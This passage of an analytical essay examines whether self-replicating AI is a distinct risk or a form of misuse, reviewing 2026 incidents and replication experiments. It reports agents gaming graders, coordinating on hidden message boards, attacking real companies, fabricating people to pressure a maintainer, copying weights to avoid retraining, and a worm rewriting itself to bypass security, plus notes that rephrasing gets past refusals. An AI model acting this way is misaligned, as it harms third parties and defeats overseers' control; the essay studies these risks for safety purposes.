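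These estimates come from graders and participants, with no comparison group, and Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that people can be wrong about how much a model helps. Over the eight weeks, participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped, while participants who had them became less convinced. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision, but he wants to know what result would have crossed the threshold. He also doubts that this kind of test would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

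Some people are already interested in this kind of help. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Anthropic caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using its models for potentially dangerous biology. "Potentially dangerous" covers much legitimate work, so the headline may overstate the facts. Still, the risk of misuse already involves real people and doesn't depend on an AI system that can pay for its own operation.

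The evidence suggests that AI helps people who already have skills and money before it helps novices, which makes D hard to locate. State laboratories were dangerous without AI, so shortening their work by a few weeks may not add much risk. A model that let thousands of novices do the same work would add a great deal. Nobody has yet shown that such a model exists, so Ngo can cite biology only as a danger that may be close.

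### Hacking

The evidence on hacking is stronger. In September, OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also counts a model as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI released Astra widely, with stronger protections against harmful use.

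Anthropic's models have followed a similar path. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 at skills such as turning a security flaw into a working attack, but only modestly higher than Mythos Preview, the first model in the series. Some people think Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that these sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. But the ability is no less dangerous if two companies' models had it by June.

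These results don't measure damage. In the formula from Murray and colleagues, a better model raises the chance that an attack succeeds, and perhaps the number of attempts, but total damage also depends on how many people want to attack and how much each success harms the victim. A model can reach the Critical level in a month when nothing terrible happens. Still, it is fairly clear which capability comes first, because AI that can hack well-defended systems is already a commercial product.

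This both supports and weakens Ngo's argument. In 2024, he expected a significant gap between the ability to replicate and expert-level hacking, which he found more threatening. Expert-level hacking then appeared in an ordinary deployed model, much as his argument predicts. But his outlaws were weak partly because they lacked that ability. A replicating system that can break into well-protected computers can take them instead of renting servers under a false name. As models get better at hacking, D and R may both come within reach at nearly the same time.

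The AI models that are best at hacking currently have weights that their developers keep private. A self-replicating population of equally capable models could start only if those weights were stolen or open-weight models caught up. Until then, defenders can use the best models. Epoch AI notes that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure important software. How much the delay protects people depends on whether the owners of ordinary computers install the fixes.

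### AI systems inside their developers

Ngo's "sensitive tasks" include the work that AI companies give to their own models. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whether AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, in which agents run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against security measures. It expected the agents to get substantially better at this within months.

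A rogue deployment inside an AI company avoids nearly all the difficulties of surviving outside one. It can use the company's chips and electricity, and one more running process may not stand out among thousands. This supports Ngo's claim about where the danger lies. An agent that couldn't keep a translation business going for a week might still cause trouble inside the company that made it.

But the finding separates the two dangers less neatly than Ngo does. METR asked how robust a rogue deployment could be, meaning how hard it would be to get rid of, and Segerie fears that copies on the internet would be hard to get rid of too. An agent with a hidden foothold at a developer would also be close to the model's weights. It could send them out and start a population elsewhere, with a far better model than the one the translator downloaded.

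METR disclosed several limits of its pilot. Companies could withdraw silently before they approved the release of any private information, and they could redact whatever they wanted. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solid enough nor very relevant, and it acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement calls. It stands by its conclusions, but they describe the models of early 2026, and the companies have since released several stronger ones.

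### Research that speeds up

If replicating systems have to keep pace with the leading companies, it matters how fast those companies improve their models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Its staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

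The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, but the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

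At face value, the doubled pace of AI progress makes things harder for an escaped model. If a model escaped today and nobody improved it, after a year it would be two years' progress behind its former owner, instead of one year's at the old pace. The escaped copies could try to do AI research too, but they would have very little compute for experiments, while Anthropic has both the AI researchers and the machines.

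The acceleration also supports Ngo's claim that the most sensitive jobs are inside the companies. If AI now accounts for most of the speed-up, AI systems already play a large part in making their successors. A misaligned system could then affect the next model without copying any files outside the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

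Ngo's conditional is reassuring only if there is time to learn from the first danger before the second arrives, and faster research shortens that time. The developers' lead over any outlaw grows, but outlaws also become more capable sooner, whenever someone publishes or steals a newer model. If thieves steal a model's weights in 2027, they will have a much more capable system than they would have had at the old pace, even if it is further behind the best models.

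### What replication could do to a slowdown

Greenblatt agreed with most of Ngo's argument but raised a way replication could matter that it doesn't cover. If AI becomes dangerous enough that governments and companies make a serious effort to slow its development, Greenblatt suggested, fairly powerful AI systems loose in the world might make that effort 20% less likely to work. This figure was a rough guess in a discussion thread.

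In Ngo's account, the outlaw systems fall behind because the leading companies keep improving theirs. A slowdown would stop the law-abiding companies, while the replicating systems would go on improving themselves as best they can. Copies that had been harmless and behind may then start to catch up. Governments would have to choose between letting the companies resume and letting the gap close.

Replicating systems might also be harder to include in a slowdown than people are. A secret human project needs employees, who can be noticed, questioned or persuaded to inform on it, and their time limits how much research it can do. Greenblatt pointed out that a group of capable AI systems would supply its own skilled labour. He added that serious rogue systems are most likely if misalignment is a big problem, which is also when a slowdown is most needed.

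His 20% could be a relative reduction or a drop in percentage points. If a slowdown would otherwise work half the time, its chance of success falls from 50% to 40% on the first reading and to 30% on the second. If the slowdown is the last thing preventing a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe rises from 50% to 60% or 70%. The replicating systems may have done nothing worse than survive, and the catastrophe may come from a company's own model. Replication has still added a lot to the risk, even though D is lower than R.

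Ngo replied that a world able to pause AI development could also easily hold back replicating agents. He compared worrying about them to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme while the United States and China race to build something far more destructive than a nuclear bomb. In his analogy, North Korea's programme is a real problem but falls further behind every year, and if the two big powers had the will to stop racing, they could also pressure North Korea. He also argued that the more work rogue systems do, the easier they are to detect.

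Greenblatt gave Ngo's claim about a 60% chance of being right, which he didn't think was enough to feel fine about. The analogy with North Korea is incomplete because China can influence the North Korean government, which is easy to locate and wants things from its neighbours. A scattered population of copies has no government to put pressure on, so containing it would mean finding the hardware it runs on in every country that has suitable chips.

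Early replicating systems might also help bring about a slowdown. Clumsy ones that caused visible but limited damage might frighten governments into acting while the danger was still manageable. Greenblatt's figure leaves out this effect because it assumes that a serious effort is already under way. If the chance of success falls from 50% to 40%, the chance of a serious attempt would have to rise by a quarter to make up for it, for example from 40% to 50%. A dramatic incident could easily cause such a rise. A slow increase in scam emails from abandoned translation agents probably wouldn't, because people are used to scam emails.

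## The case that replication is another form of misuse

Every computer worm that has done serious damage began with a person who wrote and released it. People who regard replicating AI as another form of misuse expect a similar pattern, in which someone downloads a model, tells it to spread, and profits from the results, leaving the police with a crime to investigate and malicious software to remove. On this view, the translator is an odd case to plan around because she meant no harm. The extortionist matters more because he may notice that a worm could attack the dental clinics faster than he can.

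The first replicating population to do real damage will probably be one that somebody released on purpose, though it doesn't follow that all later ones will be. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* points out that a leading model that set out to replicate on its own would have to steal or recreate its weights, and might then need specialised hardware. A criminal can download a smaller open-weight model and rent a chip that runs it for one or two dollars an hour. Criminals and state-backed groups also have obvious motives, such as evading sanctions or keeping a foothold in a network whose owners are trying to remove them.

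### Four cases between a tool and an independent agent

It can be hard to decide whether a person misused an AI system or the system acted by itself, even in imagined cases where every fact is known. Four such cases, all set in 2028, range from a supervised tool to an agent that nobody directs.

A financial firm trains a model to trade, tells it to use only its allotted money, and gives it free access to the market. Security is lax, so the model can also read the firm's private data. It learns to trade ahead of the firm's own customers and to exploit inside information. An employee occasionally reviews the trades, sees nothing obviously illegal, and doesn't look further. The firm didn't ask for this, but it could have prevented it by restricting access to the data, and it can stop it at any time by switching the model off. A lawyer would probably call the firm negligent.

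In the second case, a terrorist group wants to blackmail a government into freeing a prisoner. It asks an agent to make a secret plan and present it before anyone acts on it. The agent considers kidnapping an official but isn't sure that would work, so it tries the plan on a stranger first. It hires contractors, tells them they are helping with a surprise party, and has the victim locked in a rented room. Then it reports that the plan is feasible. The terrorists lose their nerve, turn the agent off and delete its records, which were the only record of where the victim was. They never learn that somebody is in the room. They intended a serious crime, but a different one from the kidnapping the agent carried out.

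The third case starts inside an AI company, where a safety team asks a partly trained model to build an autonomous version of itself, solely to test whether it can. The model hides its work, copies itself onto an insecure network and appears to have failed. Days later, the copy reasons about what an autonomous AI would do. Since such systems are mostly illegal, it concludes that it must be malevolent and starts to hide and gather resources.

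Finally, some enthusiasts build an agent and tell it to choose its own goals. It soon earns enough to cover its costs, and it checks in with them politely. After three months it rarely asks them anything and they no longer know how to instruct it, but they keep quiet because it pays them large dividends. It eventually controls most of the world's capital through intermediaries.

These cases support the misuse view in one respect. Each system was following instructions that somebody gave it, so none of the cases requires a model to develop purposes of its own. People become less able to step in from the first case to the last, but their responsibility doesn't steadily decline. The enthusiasts are arguably more to blame than the trading firm because they got exactly what they asked for, even though they have far less control.

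The word "misuse" is also hard to apply to these cases. Grey and Segerie's standard is human intent, by which only the terrorists are misusing anything, and even they didn't intend the harm that occurred. The other three cases count as misuse only if the word also covers carelessness, failed tests and foolish instructions. But people build and start every AI system, so nearly any disaster would then count as misuse, and calling replication a form of misuse would be true but largely uninformative.

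### A worm that outran its author

The Morris worm, one of the first to spread widely on the internet, shows how little an author's intentions can matter after a program's release. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, launched it in November 1988 to demonstrate how weak computer security was. He designed it to use little of each machine's time so that it wouldn't disturb anyone.

Morris knew that too many copies on one machine would slow it down and reveal the worm. The worm therefore checked whether a machine already had a copy before installing itself. But a programmer could protect a machine by making it falsely report a copy, so Morris had the worm install itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine. A machine that reported a copy seventy times would pick up ten unnecessary ones, each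 of which searched for more machines to infect. Computers at universities and military sites slowed to a crawl or crashed. A common estimate is that the worm reached about 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time.

When Morris saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm themselves and circulated fixes within days.

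A jury convicted Morris of computer fraud, and a judge sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction, holding that prosecutors had to show he meant to enter the computers without permission, but not that he meant to damage them. The ruling supports treating replicating AI as misuse, since it suggests that courts can punish someone for a release that goes further than they planned. A translator who rents her servers honestly would be harder to convict under such a rule, because she never meant to break into anything.

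But most of the damage from the Morris worm in 1988 came after the only person responsible had changed his mind, so it doesn't fit well under misuse if misuse means someone choosing to do harm. He had misjudged one number in a fairly short program. Someone who releases an AI agent has to predict how a much more complicated system will behave on machines they have never seen.

### What nanotechnologists concluded about replicators

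Nanotechnologists had a similar argument decades ago. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny machines that could copy themselves might spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust. This became known as the "gray goo" problem. By 2004, much of the worry had shifted from runaway accidents to people who might build such machines deliberately.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology saw no risk of creating goo by accident, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes its reasons. Goo would have to move around, protect itself from its surroundings, carry its own blueprints, digest whatever chemicals it found, and build copies from them. A nanotechnology factory would need only the last of these abilities, and its tiny fabricators would stop working if removed. The Center worried instead about blackmailers and about irresponsible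 hobbyists like those who release computer viruses. Drexler wrote in 2004 that weapons made with nanotechnology would be easier to build than replicators and more likely to attract funding.

A writer for a nanotechnology organisation went further in Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk*, calling self-replication "a poor criterion to use to judge risk". The writer compares two desktop factories that make the same range of products. One turns simple chemicals into microscopic building blocks and then into goods. The other only assembles ready-made blocks, which is perhaps a tenth of the work. It would be fairly easy to design the second factory to copy itself, while the first would need about a hundred times as much machinery to do so. Yet a hostile government that wanted to master nanotechnology would learn far more from the first, so the factory that can't replicate is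 the more dangerous one.

In AI, an agent that copies 50 kilobytes of text and relies on a company's model to generate its outputs is like the second factory, because someone else supplies the hard part. A model that could help design a virus but couldn't rent a server is more like the first. Ranking the two by their ability to replicate would put the less dangerous one first.

However, the example compares the machines by their usefulness to a government, which is a measure of uplift. Replication is, unsurprisingly, a poor guide to uplift. Both factories also run on supplies that somebody has to buy, so neither could escape its owner's control. The example doesn't cover a replicator that finds its own supplies, the kind Drexler had warned about.

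The reassurance that nobody is likely to build a dangerous replicator by accident also applies less well to AI than to nanotechnology. Nobody selling a nanotechnology factory would have a reason to make its parts mobile or able to live off random chemicals. AI companies have a reason to build agents that install software, manage servers and earn money, because customers want them. Together, those abilities are most of what an AI system needs to replicate, so a company could build a capable replicator without intending to.

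Even the people who thought abuse was the main problem, and that a person would be to blame for any disaster, wanted special rules for replicators. Freitas called in 2000 for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with machines that forage for materials and copy themselves, though he exempted software simulations. Drexler and Chris Phoenix wrote in 2004 that building anything like a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine "can and should be prohibited".

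### Would AI systems replicate unasked?

The misuse view would be much weaker if AI systems started copying themselves without being told to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, after two years of testing leading models. Success on simplified replication tasks had risen from 5% to 60%, but AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The findings cover models released up to October 2025.

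When tests find no attempts, the number of runs determines how common attempts could still be. If something never happens in n independent trials, statisticians can usually be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. If AISI had watched 3,000 runs (an invented figure), the true rate could still be as high as one in a thousand, and a company running a million agents a day might see up to a thousand attempts daily. Even this estimate assumes that agents in ordinary use have the same incentives as agents in tests.

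Other researchers have seen models try to replicate when given a reason to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* summarises several such experiments. In one from 2025, over half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of machines and were under pressure to keep a service running. In another, models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. In a third, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents implying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

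These results are compatible with AISI's, because the experimenters supplied a motive and an opportunity, whereas AISI was looking for unprompted attempts. That difference is probably not very reassuring, since deployed agents will encounter motives and opportunities too. Many will learn that a newer model is about to replace them. As the same paper notes, developers are also training models to pursue long tasks, and an agent is more likely to finish a long task if nobody switches it off. That is a prediction about where training leads, and the experiments don't show that current models have any lasting wish to replicate.

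"Unasked" is also ambiguous. People tend to imagine a model that adopts replication as its own goal, but a model might also replicate because doing so helps it complete an ordinary task someone gave it. The second case is enough to defeat the misuse view, because a person who sets an ordinary task isn't misusing anything. Evidence from 2026 shows models doing other harmful things to complete ordinary tasks.

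### Agents at war over a server

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the closest thing to unrequested replication. Anthropic started three copies of the same Claude model on separate virtual machines and told each one to rewrite a program on a fourth machine. Each copy was to use a different programming language, so at most one could succeed. Anthropic didn't tell the copies about each other. It let them work for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

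The agents noticed that something kept undoing their work and quickly decided that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of accounts, wrote programs to find and stop their rivals' programs, and planted malware disguised as another agent's work. Anthropic describes the malware as self-replicating and increasingly aggressive.

Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one agent winning by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although the agents had often locked each other out first. Some agents apologised, removed their malware and asked for a human to step in. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up on what their users had asked for.

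Self-replicating malware doesn't need a malicious author. None of the three imaginary users decided to attack. Each wanted something reasonable, and the fight started because their wishes conflicted.

The study still doesn't show an AI system replicating itself unasked. The agents wrote self-copying programs, but they didn't copy their own weights or set up new agents. Such programs are far simpler than an agent and can't plan. The agents also had full administrative control of the shared machine, so they didn't have to break in. Anthropic had designed the experiment to produce a conflict, but it based the design on behaviour it had seen in real use, which makes the result harder to dismiss as an artefact of the set-up.

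### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, several developers and AISI disclosed that models under test had attacked real organisations. The largest case began at OpenAI during a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software using one particular flaw. The agents were instructed to use only that flaw. OpenAI also meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another.

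Many of the tasks were impossible, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on these tasks discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages, and turned it into a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

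The agents were trying to cheat. They had worked out the answers to their tasks within hours, but expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answers the wrong way. They were looking for files on Hugging Face that would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this kind of cheating, so the attack gained them nothing.

OpenAI had asked for nothing like this, and many agents recognised that it wasn't allowed. But nothing in this suggests that the agents were trying to multiply. Their numbers grew because OpenAI kept launching new batches for its test. OpenAI had also trained agents to cooperate in some settings, and thinks this habit spread to settings where it was unwelcome.

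The agents did reproduce their project. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another with the same task and a larger budget. That second agent then handed out assignments to hundreds of others. Some agents set up devices that would send information back to the board after their own runs had ended. Others agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. A replicating population whose copies cooperated like this would be especially dangerous. But Wijk and colleagues warn that the AI agents they used to read most of the material may have exaggerated how well coordinated the attack was. The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack.

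*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic's cases began when the company told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access and asked them to find a hidden piece of information. A mistake in the set-up had left the internet connected, and the instructions didn't limit where the models could look. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package in a public code library, and fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company that the model had no prior information about, and the model used the passwords it collected there to go further into the company's systems.

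In July, Anthropic blamed this mainly on the faulty set-up and said the models had believed the targets were part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation in September, after a longer investigation that also found a fourth incident. It now thinks the models were biased towards interpreting the evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer hints that the systems were real, the model became more willing to admit possible harm but mostly attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was conclusive.

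None of this was replication either. In July, Anthropic said no model had copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. The September investigation found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to avoid oversight. Its search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious, which suggests such behaviour was rare. However, the search was for unexpected internet access, so it could have missed a model that tried to copy itself without it.

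The incident in AISI's *Incident Report* is harder to blame on a misunderstanding about the internet, because AISI had deliberately connected the agents to it. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as it usually did to measure what models could do. It had not told the agents to leave the public alone, because it assumed well-trained models would do so without being told. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

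One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, with instructions for using accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used the accounts. As at OpenAI, the work continued after the agent that started it had finished. AISI found that some of its instructions had wrongly led agents to believe there was no legitimate solution, but a few agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet tell to what extent the agents understood that their targets were real. It doesn't report any agent escaping from its test machine.

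Meta has disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing too, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The incidents weaken the misuse view without refuting it. Models facing a difficult task have deceived people, broken into companies and recruited other agents without being asked to. It would be surprising if they never copied themselves as a harmful shortcut too. But these incidents all happened in hacking tests with some safeguards removed, where people told the models to attack something and they attacked the wrong target. An agent running a translation business has much less reason to think that breaking into a server is part of its job.

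### Starting it and stopping it

Even if the misuse view is right that people will deliberately release every replicating AI system, that doesn't settle whether anyone could stop one.

In all the 2026 incidents, somebody controlled the machines the agents were running on. AISI ended every run within an hour of its first alert. OpenAI had more trouble. On July 8, its engineers rebuilt the software store because of an earlier outage. The rebuild happened to erase the agents' message board, but they had a new one running the same day. OpenAI didn't start shutting down the test until July 19. Still, it was able to stop the agents once it decided to, because they were running on its own computers.

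Suppose the extortionist releases an AI worm against the dental clinics. On the first day, this is clearly misuse. On the tenth day, the police arrest him and he tells them everything. If the copies take orders from a server he controls, he can call them off. If he built them to operate without him, which he might well do to avoid being traced, his confession does about as little to stop them as Morris's message did to stop his worm. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes the resulting population as having "no single off switch".

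By then the case may also count as loss of control, since the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* doesn't specify who started the process. So an event can begin as misuse and become loss of control even if the software doesn't change and the AI never rebels. A court would be right to hold the extortionist responsible for everything the worm did, but the clinics and everyone else it had reached would still have to remove it from their computers.

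## What AI systems have done in replication tests

The extortionist can release an AI worm only if some model is capable enough to run it. Researchers have tested for this ability since 2023, and models have improved so quickly that results from early 2025 are a poor guide to what current models can do. In nearly all the experiments, researchers told the agent to replicate, so the results measure ability and are little evidence of whether a model would replicate unasked. The researchers also helped, for example by providing accounts or an undefended target, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what help the agent had.

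### Testing the parts separately

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and gave each the same twelve tasks. The agents succeeded in 9 of the 48 runs, all on the four easiest tasks: finding a password in a computer's files, making a phone call through an online service, listing the BBC's most-read articles, and looking up an election figure on Wikipedia.

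One of the harder tasks resembled the copying step of replication. The agents had to install GPT-J, a small open-weight model, on a rented server and get it to produce text. They had an account with a cloud company, so they didn't need to find money or prove who they were. None of them got the model running. In the best attempt, the agent rented a large server and downloaded some relevant code.

The agents also had a poor grasp of their own situation. One was supposed to make its software restart after a crash, but it wrote a command that would have shut the software down. It kept running only because the real software was on another machine. When an agent refused a task on ethical grounds, the researchers changed its refusal into an agreement and let it continue. They did this ten times while one agent tried to trick a student, who had consented to the test, into giving up a password. The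 agent still failed, partly because it researched a different person with the same name.

Kinniment and colleagues warned that these failures couldn't rule out ARA in the next generation of models.

By March 2025, a model that anyone could download was able to copy itself on request. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* summarises an experiment in which Xudong Pan and colleagues gave an agent running on the Chinese model Qwen2.5-32B direct access to the machine it was supposed to copy itself to. The agent succeeded in 70% of attempts. This was self-replication in the narrow sense, but the agent didn't have to break in anywhere or pay for anything.

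A month later, Black, Stickland and colleagues at AISI released RepliBench, a benchmark of 86 tasks in 20 families. It splits replication into four areas: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights out of the developer's systems, installing them on new hardware, and keeping the model running there for a long time. None of the five leading models tested posed a credible threat of replicating, but they succeeded at many of the components and were improving fast. The tasks they struggled with included passing the identity checks that banks and cloud companies use to confirm that a customer is a real person.

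The best of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. But it had ten attempts at each task and needed only one success. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰,

which passes 50% when p is only about 6.7%, or one success in fifteen. That is a reasonable way to find out whether a model has a skill at all. A real agent may not get ten attempts, since a company that catches it faking an identity can close its account. It also needs every part to work. If replication took ten steps and a model completed each of them 90% of the time, it would get through all ten in only 35% of attempts.

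AISI's figures for simplified replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but they should be read with the same caution. The rise shows that the skills were improving very fast, but a model that passes 60% of such tasks may still be unable to do them all in a row.

### Breaking in, copying and starting again

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, combined these steps in the experiments behind *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. An agent on one simulated computer received a single instruction to break into another on a closed network, find login details, and copy across a model and its harness, the software that lets a model run commands and use tools. A run counted as a success if the copied model answered requests on the new machine.

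Palisade tested three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus. These figures leave out runs in which the model refused the task:

| Model | Released | Took full control of the target | Copied the weights | Ended with a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 97% | 81% |

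The oldest of the three could already break into the target every time, so the later ones improved mainly at moving a very large file and getting a model to run on an unfamiliar machine. OpenAI's models also struggled with these steps. GPT-5 obtained the login details in 98% of its runs but never produced a working copy, while GPT-5.4, released seven months later, produced one in 33%. The break-in was easy partly because each target had one simple flaw, so a harder target would lower all these rates.

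Palisade had the Claude and GPT models install an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, because their own weights are on their developers' servers, out of their reach. They showed that they could set up a model on a machine they had broken into, which is most of the work of replication, but they did not copy themselves.

Among the open-weight models, Qwen3.5-122B copied itself in 19% of runs. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on one data-centre chip, did so in 33% (16 of 48 runs), though with so few runs the true rate could easily be anywhere from 22% to 47%. Another Qwen model, with 35 billion parameters, never succeeded, but its successor of the same size did in 13% of runs, so newer models can do better without being bigger.

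Counting refusals as failures would lower some of these success rates a lot. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so its rate would fall from 33% to 15%. Leaving refusals out makes sense for measuring ability, because Palisade found that rephrasing the request often got past them, and anyone who has a model's weights can train them away.

Replication can continue only if copies can copy themselves, so Palisade also started new attacks from successful copies. A first copy of Qwen3.5-122B produced a second in 9% of runs, and a second copy produced a third in 6%. The falling rates don't necessarily mean that the copies got worse, because the later targets had different flaws.

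Palisade then tried a chain outside the laboratory network. It started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with one instruction. The agent broke into a machine in the United States and installed itself there, and its copies spread to machines in Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and Palisade stopped the experiment while the last copy could still continue. One chain shows that this is possible but doesn't show how often it would work.

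Palisade had prepared every machine in the chain with a suitable chip, a known flaw and the address of the next target. None of the machines had the firewalls or monitoring that a company would normally use, and the login details were in places where real websites rarely keep them. Palisade thinks the main obstacle in the real world would be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model, but it didn't test whether an agent could find them.

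### A worm that shares its model

Most computers lack the expensive chips that Palisade's copies needed. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) designed a worm that can also use computers without such chips. When it captures a machine with a powerful chip, it installs the model there. On any other machine, it installs only the agent's software, which sends its requests to a machine that has the model, so even a cheap internet-connected device can attack other machines on its network.

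The team, led from the University of Toronto, released the worm into a simulated company network of 33 machines, five of which counted as having a suitable chip. It ran for seven days without human help, and the team repeated the experiment 15 times. On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and launched working copies on 20.4, or 62% of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one chip.

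The worm gained full control in 44% of attempts. It usually failed because its attack code was badly written, but other copies could try again later. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 82% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because some machines are harder to attack than others, but a success rate that looks low for one agent may still be enough for a population that can keep trying.

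Older worms attack a fixed list of flaws, so owners can stop them by repairing those flaws. This worm works out an attack for each machine it targets, so repairing the flaw that let it into one machine may not protect the next. Guan and colleagues included three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Using the public information about those flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

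The worm depends heavily on its harness. The researchers divided each attack into phases, gave the model advice suited to each phase, and forced it to abandon an approach after repeated failures, because otherwise it kept trying things that couldn't work. They also wrote special tools for installing new copies, without which the model kept making errors in the set-up. Using these tools, it launched a working copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over. A criminal would need a similar harness but would only have to build it once, so Guan and colleagues withheld many details of theirs.

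This complicates the use of replication tests as evidence that a model is safe. Guan and colleagues note that earlier evaluations, including RepliBench, had dismissed small open-weight models as too weak to pose a serious threat of this kind. They think these models already made good enough decisions and mainly lacked the right information when they needed it. If so, the worm confirms Kinniment and colleagues' warning that better software can make a model more capable after it has been tested.

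Guan and colleagues describe the worm as able to sustain itself on stolen computing power, but the evidence comes from two separate experiments. The team had only 30 suitable chips and wanted to run several networks at once, so in the week-long runs a shared pool of chips ran the model for every copy of the worm. In another test, the worm had to install the model on a captured machine with a real chip attached and launch a copy there, which it did in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers acknowledge that the worm may have spread faster in the week-long runs than it would for an attacker who starts with a single suitable machine.

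The network was also unusually easy to attack. Every machine had at least one flaw, every machine could reach every other, and there was no antivirus software. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the worm would perform on a network where most machines are secure.

The worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get round security controls on the machine it was using, although nobody had told it to modify itself. After seeing this, the researchers made it a rule to keep their containment measures outside the simulated machines, where the worm couldn't reach them. They also couldn't trust the worm's logs, so they checked each machine directly before counting it as captured.

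### Copies on household devices

The Toronto worm still needed a few data-centre chips. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic examined whether a replicating system could do without such chips. Their post, which is the source of the October warning about self-replicating models, describes three main experiments, each testing a different part of the problem.

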